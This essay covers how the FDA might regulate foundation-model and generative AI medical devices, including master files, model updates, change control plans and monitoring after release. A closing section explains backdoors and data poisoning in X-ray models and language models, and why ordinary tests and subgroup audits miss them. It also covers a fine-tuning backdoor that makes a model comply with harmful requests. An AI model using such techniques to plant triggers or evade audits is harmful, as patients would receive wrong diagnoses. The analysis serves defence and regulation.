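Some would say the existing rules suffice because the manufacturer must validate the whole device. Device makers have long used operating systems whose source code they have never read. On this view, if the X-ray product finds at least 85% of collapsed lungs in every important group of patients, it hardly matters how the encoder's developer chose the pretraining images. A good test would prove that the product works on portable X-rays, which full documentation of the pretraining wouldn't do. The FDA likewise evaluates off-the-shelf software in the context of the whole device.

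A test covers only the situations it includes. If a failure affects one patient in 1,000 at random, a test on 1,000 patients has about a 37% chance of containing no example of it. To show with 95% confidence that such a failure affects fewer than one patient in 10,000, the manufacturer would need to test about 30,000 patients without a single case. This calculation also assumes that the test patients resemble future ones. Testing on ordinary images will not reveal a backdoor, however many images are used.

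Knowing about the model also helps the manufacturer decide what to test. A manufacturer who knew the ages of the patients whose data trained each of the two retinal models would test each age group carefully, while one who didn't might spend the same money comparing results for men and women.

Under the FDA's guidance on off-the-shelf software, testing a component as a "black box", without knowledge of its internal workings, may support "some validation claims". For devices that could kill or seriously injure someone, the guidance also recommends assurance about the developer's methods, which implies that testing is not always enough.

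The missing knowledge matters less for the X-ray product than for the chatbot. The X-ray product takes one kind of image and makes one decision, so a large and varied test can cover most of the images it will receive, though it may miss rare failures and deliberate attacks. Whole-device testing provides much weaker evidence for the chatbot, because a test can include only a tiny fraction of what patients might write.

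A manufacturer can also consider documentation when it chooses a model. Suppose the X-ray product is tested on 100 patients with a collapsed lung. One encoder gives it a sensitivity of 91% but has undisclosed training data, while another gives 90% and has a published list of training images. The difference in sensitivity could easily be chance, and with the second encoder the manufacturer could check whether the training data included any test images and count the portable X-rays in it. A chatbot maker has less choice, because many of the most capable language models come from companies that disclose little about their training data.

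## Disclosure, updates and monitoring of third-party models

A manufacturer that can't see a model's training data can still test the model, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the finished device may have little more than the public summary of the FDA's review. Some summaries don't make clear whether the device contains a foundation model.

### What public summaries reveal

The FDA cleared Aidoc's CARE Multi-triage CT Body on 7 January 2026 and its CARE Multi-Triage CT on 26 February 2026. Aidoc's software picks out urgent CT scans. Both products' public summaries mention a "foundation model-based artificial intelligence (AI) system", according to Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* (SaMD is software as a medical device). A hospital can learn from that phrase what type of model it is buying, but not who trained it, on which patients, or how Aidoc would handle a new version.

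Other summaries give only indirect evidence of foundation models. Innolitics lists a Qure.ai product that replaced its older encoder with a vision transformer, and an Apple feature for detecting high blood pressure that was trained on pulse signals without human labels. Developers often use these techniques to build foundation models, but also single-task models, so neither summary establishes that the product uses a foundation model.

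Generative AI is rarer in authorised devices. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reported that no medical device on the market uses it in a regulated way. Innolitics cites UpDoc, a product the FDA cleared in December 2025, in which a language model handles the conversation, backed by a fixed protocol. The two accounts are compatible if "regulated" use means that the language model itself makes the medical decision.

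### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA's discussion paper of 18 August 2026 concerns what manufacturers of devices that use generative AI might have to show before and after release. It contains 26 questions and no requirements, and the FDA has left open whether existing law would allow the approaches it describes. Formal policy may be years away. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency's 2019 discussion paper on AI took years to lead to guidance, and in the meantime policy emerged from individual decisions. The first predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), which let a manufacturer make agreed changes without a new submission, appeared as early as 2020, before Congress had authorised them.

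*FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the FDA defines generative AI as models that imitate the structure of their input data to produce new content, such as text or images. This definition covers the chest pain chatbot but not the X-ray product, whose encoder produces only numbers for a classifier. Hidden training data and later updates are a problem for both products.

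The FDA is considering placing each generative function on two axes. One axis is how independently the function acts, in four steps:

- It gives information without directing anyone, such as a cardiovascular risk score.
- It directs someone to act, for example by urging a patient to seek emergency care.
- It takes action under a clinician's supervision.
- It takes action alone.

The other axis is how serious the harm could be if someone relied on a wrong output. According to Innolitics, the FDA gives a low place on the grid to advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy and a high place to advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain. Among functions that act alone, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

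The chatbot would therefore rank high. Adding "talk to your doctor" to each answer wouldn't lower the ranking, because the FDA would judge how directive the advice is in substance. The FDA would also consider how a realistic conversation develops, since a chatbot may begin with general information and end with instructions. Sending every patient to hospital wouldn't be a safe default either, because the FDA counts unnecessary escalation as a harm.

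In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) likens the two axes to probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971. The likeness is only partial, because independence affects whether somebody catches a wrong output in time but not how often the device produces one. A chatbot that is wrong in one conversation in ten would sit at the same point on the grid as one that is wrong in one in ten thousand, so the manufacturer would still need an ordinary risk analysis. Covington also notes that the FDA hasn't explained how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to Classes I to III.

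### Testing the finished device

Under the approach the FDA describes, the tests would apply to the finished device, not just the foundation model, because the manufacturer's settings affect the device's answers. For example, an instruction to ask about breathlessness or a filter that blocks advice on doses can change what a patient reads.

The testing would start with benchmarking, in which the manufacturer runs the device on a large set of prepared cases without involving patients. The ten proposed elements fall into four groups: safety, clinical proficiency, generalizability, and agentic conduct, meaning how well the device plans and carries out multi-step tasks. For safety, testers would check whether the chatbot recognises an emergency that becomes apparent only gradually, keeps to its purpose when a user tries to manipulate it, and admits uncertainty. Refusing reasonable requests would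 also count as a failure. The manufacturer would set the methods and pass marks in advance.

Public benchmarks are convenient but unreliable for this purpose. The questions may have been in the model's training data, or the test may be so easy that every model scores near the top. The FDA is considering whether qualified independent organisations could maintain test sets and run part of the assessment, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. As long as a test set stayed secret from developers, their models would not have been trained on it.

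Clinical confirmation would follow in one or more of five forms. The manufacturer could run the device on records of real patients, or use shadow deployment, in which the device works in a live clinic but its output doesn't affect care. The manufacturer could also hire actors to play patients, have clinicians judge real cases, or conduct a prospective study. The FDA doesn't expect a prospective study for every device.

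Many questions to the chatbot have no single correct answer. For these, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician. The panel seems the better choice for a device that advises patients on emergencies. A chatbot that only matches the median clinician is worse than about half of all clinicians, and a patient who follows its advice to stay at home won't see one of the better ones.

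Lenz observes that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation under new names. She also thinks the FDA has skipped the earlier question of how a manufacturer should write design requirements for a device whose outputs vary. Without those requirements, there is no basis for the pass marks.

### The proposed master file

Tests of the finished device reveal little about how the developer built the model. The developer may not want to share that information with device manufacturers, some of which may be its competitors. The FDA's proposed Foundation Model Device Master File would let the developer give this information to the regulator in confidence, through the existing master file programme for devices. In Morrison Foerster's *4 Questions About the FDA's Approach to Generative AI* (2026), the lawyer Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc compares this to how a gel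 capsule maker can tell the FDA what is in its capsules without giving the recipe to the drug companies that buy them.

Either the model's developer or a platform provider (a company that offers models through its own service) could submit the file to the FDA. A device manufacturer would then ask the file's holder for permission to refer to it and include the reference in its own submission. FDA reviewers could read the file alongside the manufacturer's test results, without the manufacturer seeing it.

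According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the file could cover:

- the model's architecture and the provenance of its training data
- supported uses, known limitations and the ways in which the model fails
- results on health benchmarks, including results by subgroup
- safety guardrails
- commitments about updates, and whether audit logs are available

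Filing wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use, because the FDA authorises devices, not models. One product might use a language model to explain a leaflet, while another uses the same model to advise on insulin doses.

Confidentiality makes the proposal attractive to developers but also limits its value. Suppose the file records that the model often misreads messages from people over 80. The reviewer would know this, but the manufacturer planning the chatbot's tests wouldn't. The reviewer could ask for more results in elderly patients, but only after the manufacturer had finished its study and applied. A developer could avoid this by also giving manufacturers a summary of known weaknesses under a confidentiality agreement, and the FDA could make this summary a standard part of the file.

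### Why a developer might file

The FDA acknowledges in one of its questions that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". Preparing a file and updating it for every new version costs money. A developer that promises notice of updates also gives up some freedom over when it releases them. Extra sales to device manufacturers may not be worth the trouble for a company that sells a general language model to millions of customers, and the organisation that gave away the X-ray encoder has no sales to gain.

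The strongest commercial reason to file is to avoid repetition. If ten manufacturers build devices on one language model, the developer could answer the FDA's questions once, without showing its confidential information to any of them. Innolitics expects that good disclosure could also become a selling point, because manufacturers would prefer a model that makes their devices easier to clear.

That depends on whether a master file makes clearance easier. If reviewers accepted a file as part of the assurance about a developer's methods that the FDA already recommends for high-risk devices, and asked more questions about devices without one, manufacturers would have a reason to choose models with files and developers would have a reason to prepare them. Few developers would bother if reviewers were equally satisfied with test results alone. A standard format close to the model cards that many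 developers already publish would make files easier to prepare. Developers could still leave out anything embarrassing, though, because nobody can compel them to file.

### When the provider changes the model

The FDA based its competency approach on how doctors train and qualify. But a doctor is still the same person a year after passing an exam, whereas a provider can replace a model overnight and keep its name. Yet the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to remain largely unchanged in use, as the Congressional Research Service explains. Lenz adds that under the US quality rules a design change triggers verification after release, so it is unclear what should trigger verification when the manufacturer has changed nothing.

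An update that improves a model overall can still make the device that uses it worse. Suppose the chatbot's manufacturer tests it on 300 descriptions of emergencies and 300 of harmless complaints. With the old model, the chatbot sends 270 of the emergencies to hospital and correctly reassures 210 of the harmless complaints, for an accuracy of 80%. With the new model, it gets 255 right in each set, for an accuracy of 85%. The provider could fairly call that an improvement, but the number of missed emergencies has risen from 30 to 45.

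The manufacturer's best protection is a contract that prevents the model version from changing. Hall Render advises companies to review their agreements for version control, notice of updates, audit rights and contingency plans. The contract should define what must stay the same, because a provider could leave the weights unchanged and still alter a safety filter, the system prompt or the numerical precision.

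Providers eventually retire old versions, so the manufacturer also needs advance notice, and 90 days may not be enough. The manufacturer might need a week to rerun the benchmark, a month for clinicians to grade a sample of answers, and another month to adjust the instructions and test again, which leaves about three weeks. If the change needs a new 510(k), the FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting the time the manufacturer takes to answer questions. Once the old version was retired, the manufacturer would have to take the chatbot off the market until the FDA decided.

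Notice clauses don't help if the provider breaks them or doesn't think a change is worth mentioning. In 2024 Innolitics asked the FDA whether a manufacturer could guard against this by repeating a performance test every night. The test would probably catch a large change within a day. But a language model's answers vary from run to run, and a nightly comparison at the usual 5% significance level would raise about 18 false alarms a year even if nothing changed. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but might miss a small decline. The test would also miss any decline on questions it doesn't include.

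A manufacturer that finds a problem with an updated model can return to the old one only if the provider still runs it, so the contract should guarantee access to the old model for some time after each update. The manufacturer must also keep the instructions and filters it used with the old model, because those adjusted for the new model may not suit the old one. If the old model is no longer available, the chatbot needs a safe fallback, such as a fixed questionnaire, which the manufacturer should test before release like any other part of the device.

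### What a change control plan can cover

The FDA is considering a range of controls for changes to generative devices, according to Arnold & Porter. The lightest would require the manufacturer only to document a change in its quality system, while the strictest would require the FDA's authorisation first. A PCCP falls between the two, because the FDA agrees to the change and the tests for it in advance.

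A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) describes the planned changes to a device, sets out how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their effects. The FDA's August 2025 guidance allows a manufacturer to make these changes without a new submission for each, but Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* stresses that the manufacturer must carry them out exactly as planned. A change outside the plan needs a new 510(k) if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

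For the X-ray product, a plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain its classifier on more portable X-rays without changing the encoder. The plan would specify where the new images come from and require at least 85% sensitivity on each type of machine before release. The manufacturer couldn't use the plan to extend the product to a new purpose, such as detecting tumours.

A provider's update is hard to fit into this scheme. The chatbot's manufacturer could write "move to the provider's next version" in its plan and specify every test the new version must pass, but it couldn't describe the change itself because it doesn't know what the provider will do. Reviewers would have to judge the likely effects of a model that may not exist yet. Hall Render describes the same problem, since a PCCP relies on describing changes in advance and generative systems may change in ways nobody can fully specify.

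If a device has a narrow purpose and a good benchmark, a PCCP could reasonably cover a minor revision that the provider documents. The manufacturer should expect to make a new submission for a new generation of model. No plan can cover an unannounced update, because the protocol requires the manufacturer to test the change before it is used on patients. A manufacturer that wants to use a PCCP for provider updates therefore still needs a fixed version of the model, so that it can decide when to switch.

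Few manufacturers have such plans, according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The study's researchers looked for four elements in authorised PCCPs: a list of modifications, a protocol, an impact assessment and a plan for notifying users. Of these PCCPs, 90% reported the list and 83% the protocol, but only 72% reported all four elements. Among devices with a notification plan, 70% used changes to the labelling or instructions and only 30% used direct correspondence, so users who had already read the instructions could easily miss a change to the device.

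### Monitoring after release

According to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, the FDA urged manufacturers in early 2025 to plan how they would collect and analyse performance data after release, including any shift in the data a device receives. The agency is now considering three ways for manufacturers to monitor generative devices: watching for drift (a gradual change in inputs or performance), having independent clinicians review a sample of real cases, or repeating the pre-release benchmark at intervals and comparing the results.

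All three can find a large problem that affects everyone, but they are slow to find one confined to a small group. Suppose the X-ray product handles 1,000 patients a month with the same mix as its original test, so that 80 are under 25 and 8 of those have a collapsed lung. If its sensitivity in young patients falls from 90% to 60% after a change in imaging practice, the device will miss an average of 2.4 more of those 8 patients each month.

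The device used to flag an average of 180 patients a month across all ages, and now flags 177.6. The monthly total varies by about 12 in either direction by chance, so the fall is too small to see on a chart. This table gives the approximate time needed for an 80% chance of detecting it, assuming the manufacturer knows the normal rates exactly and does one analysis at the end.

| What the manufacturer checks | Time to detect the fall |
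|---|---|
| Number of flags among all 1,000 patients a month | 17 years |
| Number of flags among the 80 patients under 25 | 16 months |
| Clinicians' review of 200 patients a month, chosen at random | 10 months |
| Clinicians' review of all 80 patients under 25 | 2 months |

Analysing the data every month would need a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms, and so would take longer. In the 10 months that random review needs, the device would miss about 24 more collapsed lungs in young patients than it would have before. Reviewing every young patient is much faster, but only a manufacturer that already suspects a problem in that group would do it. Manufacturers should therefore choose the groups most at risk before release and sample them heavily from the start.

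Watching the inputs can give an earlier warning. If new software on the X-ray machines darkens every image, the manufacturer could notice within days, though it wouldn't yet know whether the darkening does any harm.

Repeating the benchmark reveals changes in the model but not in the patients. The X-ray product's weights stay the same, so its score would too, even if its performance on patients fell. Repeating the benchmark is more useful for the chatbot, because the provider may change the model, but it can find a problem in a subgroup only if the benchmark includes enough cases from that subgroup.

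None of these methods is likely to find a backdoor, and repeating a benchmark that lacks the trigger doesn't help. If the trigger appears on one X-ray in 100,000, clinicians who review 200 patients a month have about a 2.4% chance of encountering it in a year. If they did, they would see one missed collapsed lung from a device that already misses one in ten, and would have little reason to suspect tampering. An attacker can make the trigger rarer still by putting it only on chosen patients' images.

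The FDA also asks whether AI agents could do some of the supervision, and recognises that someone would have to evaluate the agents too. Agents could review every conversation instead of a sample, which would shorten the delays in the table. But like an AI grader, an agent may share the chatbot's weaknesses.

### Less evidence before release, more after

The FDA's most important question is whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative device's benefits and risks if the manufacturer monitors it closely after release. Innolitics, a consultancy that has proposed this trade to the FDA since 2024, argues that a study before release tests one version of a model on one group of patients, months before launch, while monitoring continues for as long as the device is in use and can catch failures that nobody predicted. It adds that the cost of early studies can bankrupt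 a company before it sells anything. Innolitics' clients would benefit from the trade, but its argument about evidence is sound, if incomplete.

Monitoring after release can gather far more cases than a test before release. The X-ray product's pre-release test included 8 young patients with a collapsed lung. If 50 hospitals each used the device on 1,000 patients a month, they would see about 400 such patients a month. If every hospital reported its results, the manufacturer could collect in less than two weeks the 139 cases it needs to estimate sensitivity to within 5 percentage points.

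That condition is easier to meet for the X-ray product than for the generative devices the FDA is asking about. A radiologist reads every X-ray, so the correct answer is available within hours or days. Monitoring is weakest when a device sends people away from care, which is also when its mistakes are most dangerous. If the chatbot tells a man with chest pain to stay at home, its manufacturer may never learn that he had a heart attack. Clinicians who review the conversation can judge only what he typed.

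Earlier FDA guidance on weighing benefits and risks already allowed data collected after release to make up for some uncertainty before release, but Lenz says that in her experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this. She thinks monitoring duties may need new legal powers or changes to the quality rules. The Paragon Health Institute, a health policy think tank, warns that monitoring won't become widespread if it costs too much or burdens staff, and that companies and hospitals need enough incentive to take part. A manufacturer has less reason to look hard for faults after launch than when it must prove its case before it can sell.

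The exchange is reasonable when a wrong output does limited harm, the correct answer soon becomes known, and the manufacturer can withdraw the device quickly. It is a poor exchange for the chest pain chatbot, because patients would bear the risk while the evidence accumulated, and the FDA would have to act against a product that hospitals already relied on.

A petition before the FDA would go further for some non-generative devices. According to FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemption From Premarket Notification*, the petitioner wants the agency to exempt several types of radiology software from 510(k) review under certain conditions. These include the triage type to which the X-ray product belongs.

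### Who should be responsible

The comment period on the discussion paper closed on 19 October 2026. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing hospitals and doctors urged the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices. The groups argued that the companies are best placed to evaluate the tools they make. According to MedTech Dive, hospitals and medical groups had made the same argument about monitoring in earlier comments to the FDA.

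The American Hospital Association had also suggested a version of the FDA's trade, arguing that detailed monitoring plans, with extra controls where appropriate, could make clearance simpler, according to 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight*. This is consistent with wanting manufacturers to do the monitoring, since hospitals would get new products sooner and manufacturers would do most of the work.

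The AMA, which represents US doctors, called for risk-based oversight that "protects patients while supporting responsible medical device innovation". Almost every commenter could agree with that wording, but the association also takes the more distinctive position that physicians should direct health AI. Henry describes this position in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, along with the association's view that the technology must meet high standards.

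Device makers have been more wary of new duties. AdvaMed, their largest US lobby group, told the FDA after a 2024 advisory meeting that the agency already had enough power to regulate generative AI, according to RAPS's *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach*. The American College of Radiology disagreed and wanted the FDA to update its pathways. In the earlier comments on monitoring, the manufacturers' group MDMA said that locked models, which don't change on their own, may carry lower risk and not need monitoring after release. But a locked model can still perform worse when the patients or equipment change. The locked X-ray product in the monitoring example lost a third of its sensitivity in young patients.

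The US Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device manufacturers, model providers and health systems, supports using the two axes to guide risk management and evidence gathering. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects to using them as "a de facto new classification system" and asks for objective criteria and worked examples for placing a device on each axis. It also warns that sharp boundaries would encourage manufacturers to design around the categories instead of reducing the risk. This criticism is fair because a manufacturer could rephrase the chatbot's advice until it counted as information, and patients would still follow it.

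The Chamber also prefers tests of specific tasks to broad claims of "competency". It argues that risk should depend on how an output leads to clinical action and whether a qualified person checks it first, so a function isn't riskier merely because patients use it. The chest pain chatbot is still a high-risk device by that standard, because the patient acts on its advice at once and nobody checks it.

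Making "developers" accountable doesn't specify which company is responsible. The FDA holds the device manufacturer responsible for the finished product, but only the chatbot's model provider knows what changed in an update, and only hospitals know what happened to the patients who came in. A manufacturer that is a large enough customer can secure the provider's cooperation by contract. Manufacturers also need hospitals to send back final diagnoses, so hospitals have to do some of the monitoring.

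## Backdoors in medical models

Contracts and monitoring help when a provider changes a model openly or makes a mistake, but they help much less when someone deliberately tampers with a model and hides it. For example, the tampered X-ray product clears a patient with a collapsed lung when the X-ray has a small mark on it.

### Two measures

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, describe a user who has someone else train a model and accepts it only if it reaches a target accuracy on the user's own validation data. A backdoored model meets two conditions. It reaches the target, although the attacker has never seen the validation data, and on any input that contains the trigger it gives a different answer from an honestly trained model. Researchers usually measure the two conditions like this:

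clean accuracy = correct answers on inputs without the trigger / all inputs without the trigger

attack success rate = triggered inputs that get the attacker's chosen answer / all triggered inputs

The second measure leaves out inputs for which the attacker's answer would be right anyway.

*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) reports attack success and clean accuracy for a small network that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels. With 1% of the training images poisoned, the attack succeeded on 98.9% of triggered images, and accuracy on clean images was 86.9%, against 86.6% for networks trained on unpoisoned data. With 10% poisoned, the attack succeeded on every triggered image, but clean accuracy fell to 75.6% on average and varied widely between runs. An attacker who poisons too many images may therefore fail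 to preserve normal accuracy on clean ones.

An attack success rate should be compared with the device's normal miss rate. The X-ray product misses 10% of collapsed lungs, so if testers add a mark to 100 images of collapsed lungs and the device misses 12, the mark probably has no effect. If it misses 97, the mark is almost certainly the cause, either because it triggers a backdoor or because it covers something important. Ideally, the testers would also run an untampered model on the same marked images to help distinguish the two. Clean accuracy can be high even if a device misses most cases of a rare condition, so a manufacturer should look at sensitivity and specificity on clean images instead.

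*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) adds a third measure, near-trigger accuracy, which is how often the model still behaves normally when an input contains a similar but different trigger. It stayed high in the paper's experiments, so a tester who guesses the trigger almost correctly may see nothing unusual.

### Related problems

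Several other problems resemble backdoors but need different remedies.

| Problem | Deliberate? | What the attacker changes | When it causes trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental shortcut | No | Nothing | When a misleading feature is present |
| Input altered at the time of use | Yes | The patient's image or message | On the altered input |
| Data poisoning without a trigger | Yes | Training data | On a whole topic or group, or everywhere |
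| Malicious code in a model file | Yes | The file containing the model | When a computer loads or runs the file |
| Backdoor | Yes | Training data or weights | When the trigger is present |

A shortcut and a backdoor can work in the same way inside a model, which has learned that an irrelevant feature predicts an answer. A model learns a shortcut by accident from a pattern that is common enough in its training data, so a test at other hospitals has a fair chance of exposing it. An attacker who plants a backdoor can choose a feature that hardly ever occurs, so the same test may miss it.

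An attacker who alters an input at the time of use exploits a weakness in a model that nobody has tampered with, for example by changing an image slightly so that the model produces a wrong result. Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain a threat even if researchers fixed that weakness, because neural networks are supposed to recognise particular features and treat them specially. For a chatbot, the equivalent of altering an image is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document that the model reads.

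Backdoor attacks that work through training data are a kind of data poisoning. An attacker can also poison data without a trigger, for example to make a model less accurate for everyone. Ordinary tests would probably catch that loss of accuracy.

Malicious code is a more conventional security problem than a backdoor. Some model file formats can contain code that runs when someone loads the file, and that code could steal patient records without changing the model's predictions. Formats that store only numbers prevent this, but they don't prevent backdoors, which are in the numbers themselves.

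### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

If the trigger appears at random in a share *q* of cases, the chance that a test on *n* cases includes at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If the trigger appears on one X-ray in 100,000, a test on 1,000 patients has about a 1% chance of including it. The trigger makes the device clear a patient, so it can cause a miss only if the patient has a collapsed lung. Only 100 of the test patients do, which lowers the chance that the test includes such a case to about 0.1%. For a 95% chance of including one, the manufacturer would need to test about 300,000 patients with a collapsed lung.

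A triggered case could also pass as an ordinary error, for example during monitoring after release. The device would miss 11 collapsed lungs instead of 10, and a manufacturer that examined all 11 X-rays might still not suspect the mark that triggered the backdoor, because X-rays often carry marks.

The formula also assumes that the trigger occurs in the population the test patients come from. If the attacker adds the mark only after the device is on sale, *q* is zero in the test and no number of patients is enough.

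### Where tampering could enter

An attacker has to plant the behaviour while someone is building or updating the model, and later get an input containing the trigger to the device. An attacker could plant the behaviour at several points in the X-ray product's supply chain.

One way to insert a backdoor is through the public datasets on which developers train encoders. Anyone who can add images to such a dataset, or replace the copy that people download, may influence every model trained on it. For language models, the equivalent is the public web. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of a typical pretraining dataset.

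Labelling contractors could also introduce a backdoor, since they can change an image's label without altering the image. Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that honest labelling errors are so common that deliberate ones may be hard to notice.

Downloaded weights give an attacker the most control, because whoever trained the encoder chose both the data and the training method. Someone else could also alter the file afterwards. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024) describes planting false medical facts in a language model by changing 1.1% of its weights. The researchers tested 1,025 facts, and the model still performed well on other biomedical tasks. Gu and colleagues found that people often obtained pretrained models in ways that would let an attacker substitute a tampered one. The device manufacturer's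 digital fingerprint shows that a hospital runs the file the manufacturer tested, but not that the file was clean when the manufacturer downloaded it.

A manufacturer that fine-tunes a model adds more training data, often from hospitals or contractors. In *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine*, poisoned fine-tuning examples shifted a model's medical recommendations while its scores on public medical benchmarks stayed level.

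Retraining after release repeats these risks. Suppose the X-ray manufacturer retrains its classifier on customers' images under a predetermined change control plan. Someone at one hospital could add altered images to the training data, and the new version would still pass the plan's tests because none of the test images carries the trigger.

### Experiments on images

Gu and colleagues published the best-known early demonstration of a backdoor. They poisoned the training data of a network that reads US traffic signs so that it would mistake a stop sign with a sticker on it for a speed limit sign. They tried three stickers. The tampered networks misread more than 90% of stop signs with a sticker, while their average accuracy on ordinary signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained on clean data.

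Their second experiment is closer to the X-ray product. They kept the image-processing layers of a tampered network fixed and trained new final layers to classify Swedish signs, much as the X-ray manufacturer trains its own classifier on a fixed encoder. Compared with a network built from an untampered one, the new network was slightly more accurate on ordinary signs (74.9% against 72.7%) but less accurate on signs with the sticker (61.6% against 70.2%). The backdoor survived in a much weaker form, which reduced accuracy but didn't let the attacker choose the answer. When the researchers amplified the backdoor, accuracy on signs with the sticker fell to 45.1%, but accuracy on ordinary signs also fell, to 68.3%, which a careful buyer might notice.

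In 2017, an attacker who tampered with an encoder gained only loose control over the products built on it. Later attacks, such as BAPLe, target medical foundation models directly.

### Experiments on language models

Two experiments from 2025 often come up in discussions of medical chatbots, but only one involved a backdoor.

Alber and colleagues published the other study, on medical misinformation, in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. They trained language models on altered copies of The Pile, a public training dataset. According to TechSpot, they replaced 0.5% or 1% of the material on one of three medical topics with convincing misinformation generated by GPT-3.5. The models gave more harmful answers on that topic and on medical topics that the researchers hadn't targeted.

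When the researchers reduced the share of training data they replaced to 0.001%, more than 7% of answers still contained incorrect information, TechSpot reports. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* describes that amount as 2,000 articles, or one million of 100 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and reports a 4.8% increase in harmful content. The 7% figure is a share of answers and the 4.8% figure is an increase, so they don't conflict. The 7% figure is hard to interpret without the error rate of an unpoisoned model, since those make mistakes too.

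Popular open-source benchmarks failed to identify the poisoned models, according to NYU Langone, the health system where some of the researchers work. But the attack had no trigger, so anyone who asked about an affected topic could get a false answer, and a tester who did so and checked the facts could have found the problem. The researchers also built a tool that compares a model's answers with a database of medical relationships, and it caught 91.9% of the harmful content in a simulation. A chatbot with a well-hidden backdoor could pass both kinds of check until somebody used the trigger.

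Souly and colleagues tested a triggered backdoor in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained the models from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish after a certain phrase. In 72 training runs, 100 documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

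Researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison. In these experiments, the number of documents mattered far more than the percentage. The same was true of fine-tuning, where the backdoor made an 8-billion-parameter model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. A chatbot manufacturer therefore can't count on diluting a few hundred bad examples with good ones. This may not hold for every kind of attack, however. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes one that depends on the percentage.

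The planted behaviours were simple, such as producing gibberish or switching from English to German. A backdoor that subtly changed advice about chest pain might need more documents. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), three of four attacks survived that later training when 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned, and simple ones such as the gibberish attack survived at 0.001%. The lower figure is still about six times the share that sufficed in Souly and colleagues' largest models, so nobody has yet shown that a backdoor planted with that smaller share would survive in a finished chatbot.

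### Planted underdiagnosis

Kulkarni and colleagues planted a bias without using an artificial trigger. They took 26,684 chest X-rays labelled for signs of pneumonia, chose a group of patients, and changed some of that group's positive labels to "no finding" before training. They repeated this for 17 groups defined by sex, age or both, and at seven rates, from none to all of the group's positive labels. They didn't alter the test labels. Patients under 20 supplied about 6% of the training images, so even changing all of their positive labels affected less than 6% of all training labels.

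The models missed more disease in targeted groups such as women and patients under 20, with no significant effect on overall performance. The bias generally persisted when the researchers tested the models on X-rays from Boston and Stanford, except in patients under 20, who are rare in those collections. When the researchers targeted females under 20, the models did worse on males under 20 instead, though both groups were small.

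This attack has features of both bias and a backdoor. If being under 20 counts as a trigger, the model meets both of Gu and colleagues' conditions: it works normally for other patients, and it gives the attacker's answer more often when the trigger is present. The model can detect the trigger because X-rays contain signs of a patient's age. But the trigger occurs naturally in a known share of patients, so nobody has to add it to an image, and any reasonably large test will include it. The result meets the usual definition of bias and harms patients in the same way as accidental bias.

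### What a subgroup audit would catch

Kulkarni and colleagues overstate their result when they call their attack undetectable. They showed that overall performance doesn't reveal it, and that AUC may not reveal it even within the targeted group. When they altered three quarters of the positive labels for patients under 20, AUC in that group didn't change significantly, but the model missed a significantly larger share of disease cases. If the scores of all young patients fall together, their ranking and therefore the AUC stay the same, but more ill patients fall below the threshold. An audit should therefore measure sensitivity in each group at the threshold that hospitals will use.

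Detecting an attack also depends on the choice of comparison. With half of the positive labels altered, the model still missed disease less often in patients under 20 than in patients overall, by 4 percentage points, but with three quarters altered it missed disease more often in the younger patients, by 5 points. Neither gap was statistically significant. An attacker who altered a share of labels between these two levels could make the model worse for young patients without creating a gap between them and patients overall.

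A fixed minimum sensitivity for each group limits the harm an attacker can do undetected. Suppose the X-ray product would find 95% of collapsed lungs in patients under 25 without tampering, and an attacker reduces this to 88%. Those patients are worse off, but the device still meets the 85% minimum the manufacturer promised. The manufacturer has no untampered version to compare it with, so the audit finds nothing wrong. If the attacker pushed sensitivity below 85%, a large enough test would reveal it.

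The original test is too small. A device that found only 60% of collapsed lungs in young patients would have about an 11% chance of finding at least seven of the eight cases in the test and appearing to pass. The attacker could also choose a group that the manufacturer doesn't examine, such as elderly women X-rayed on portable machines.

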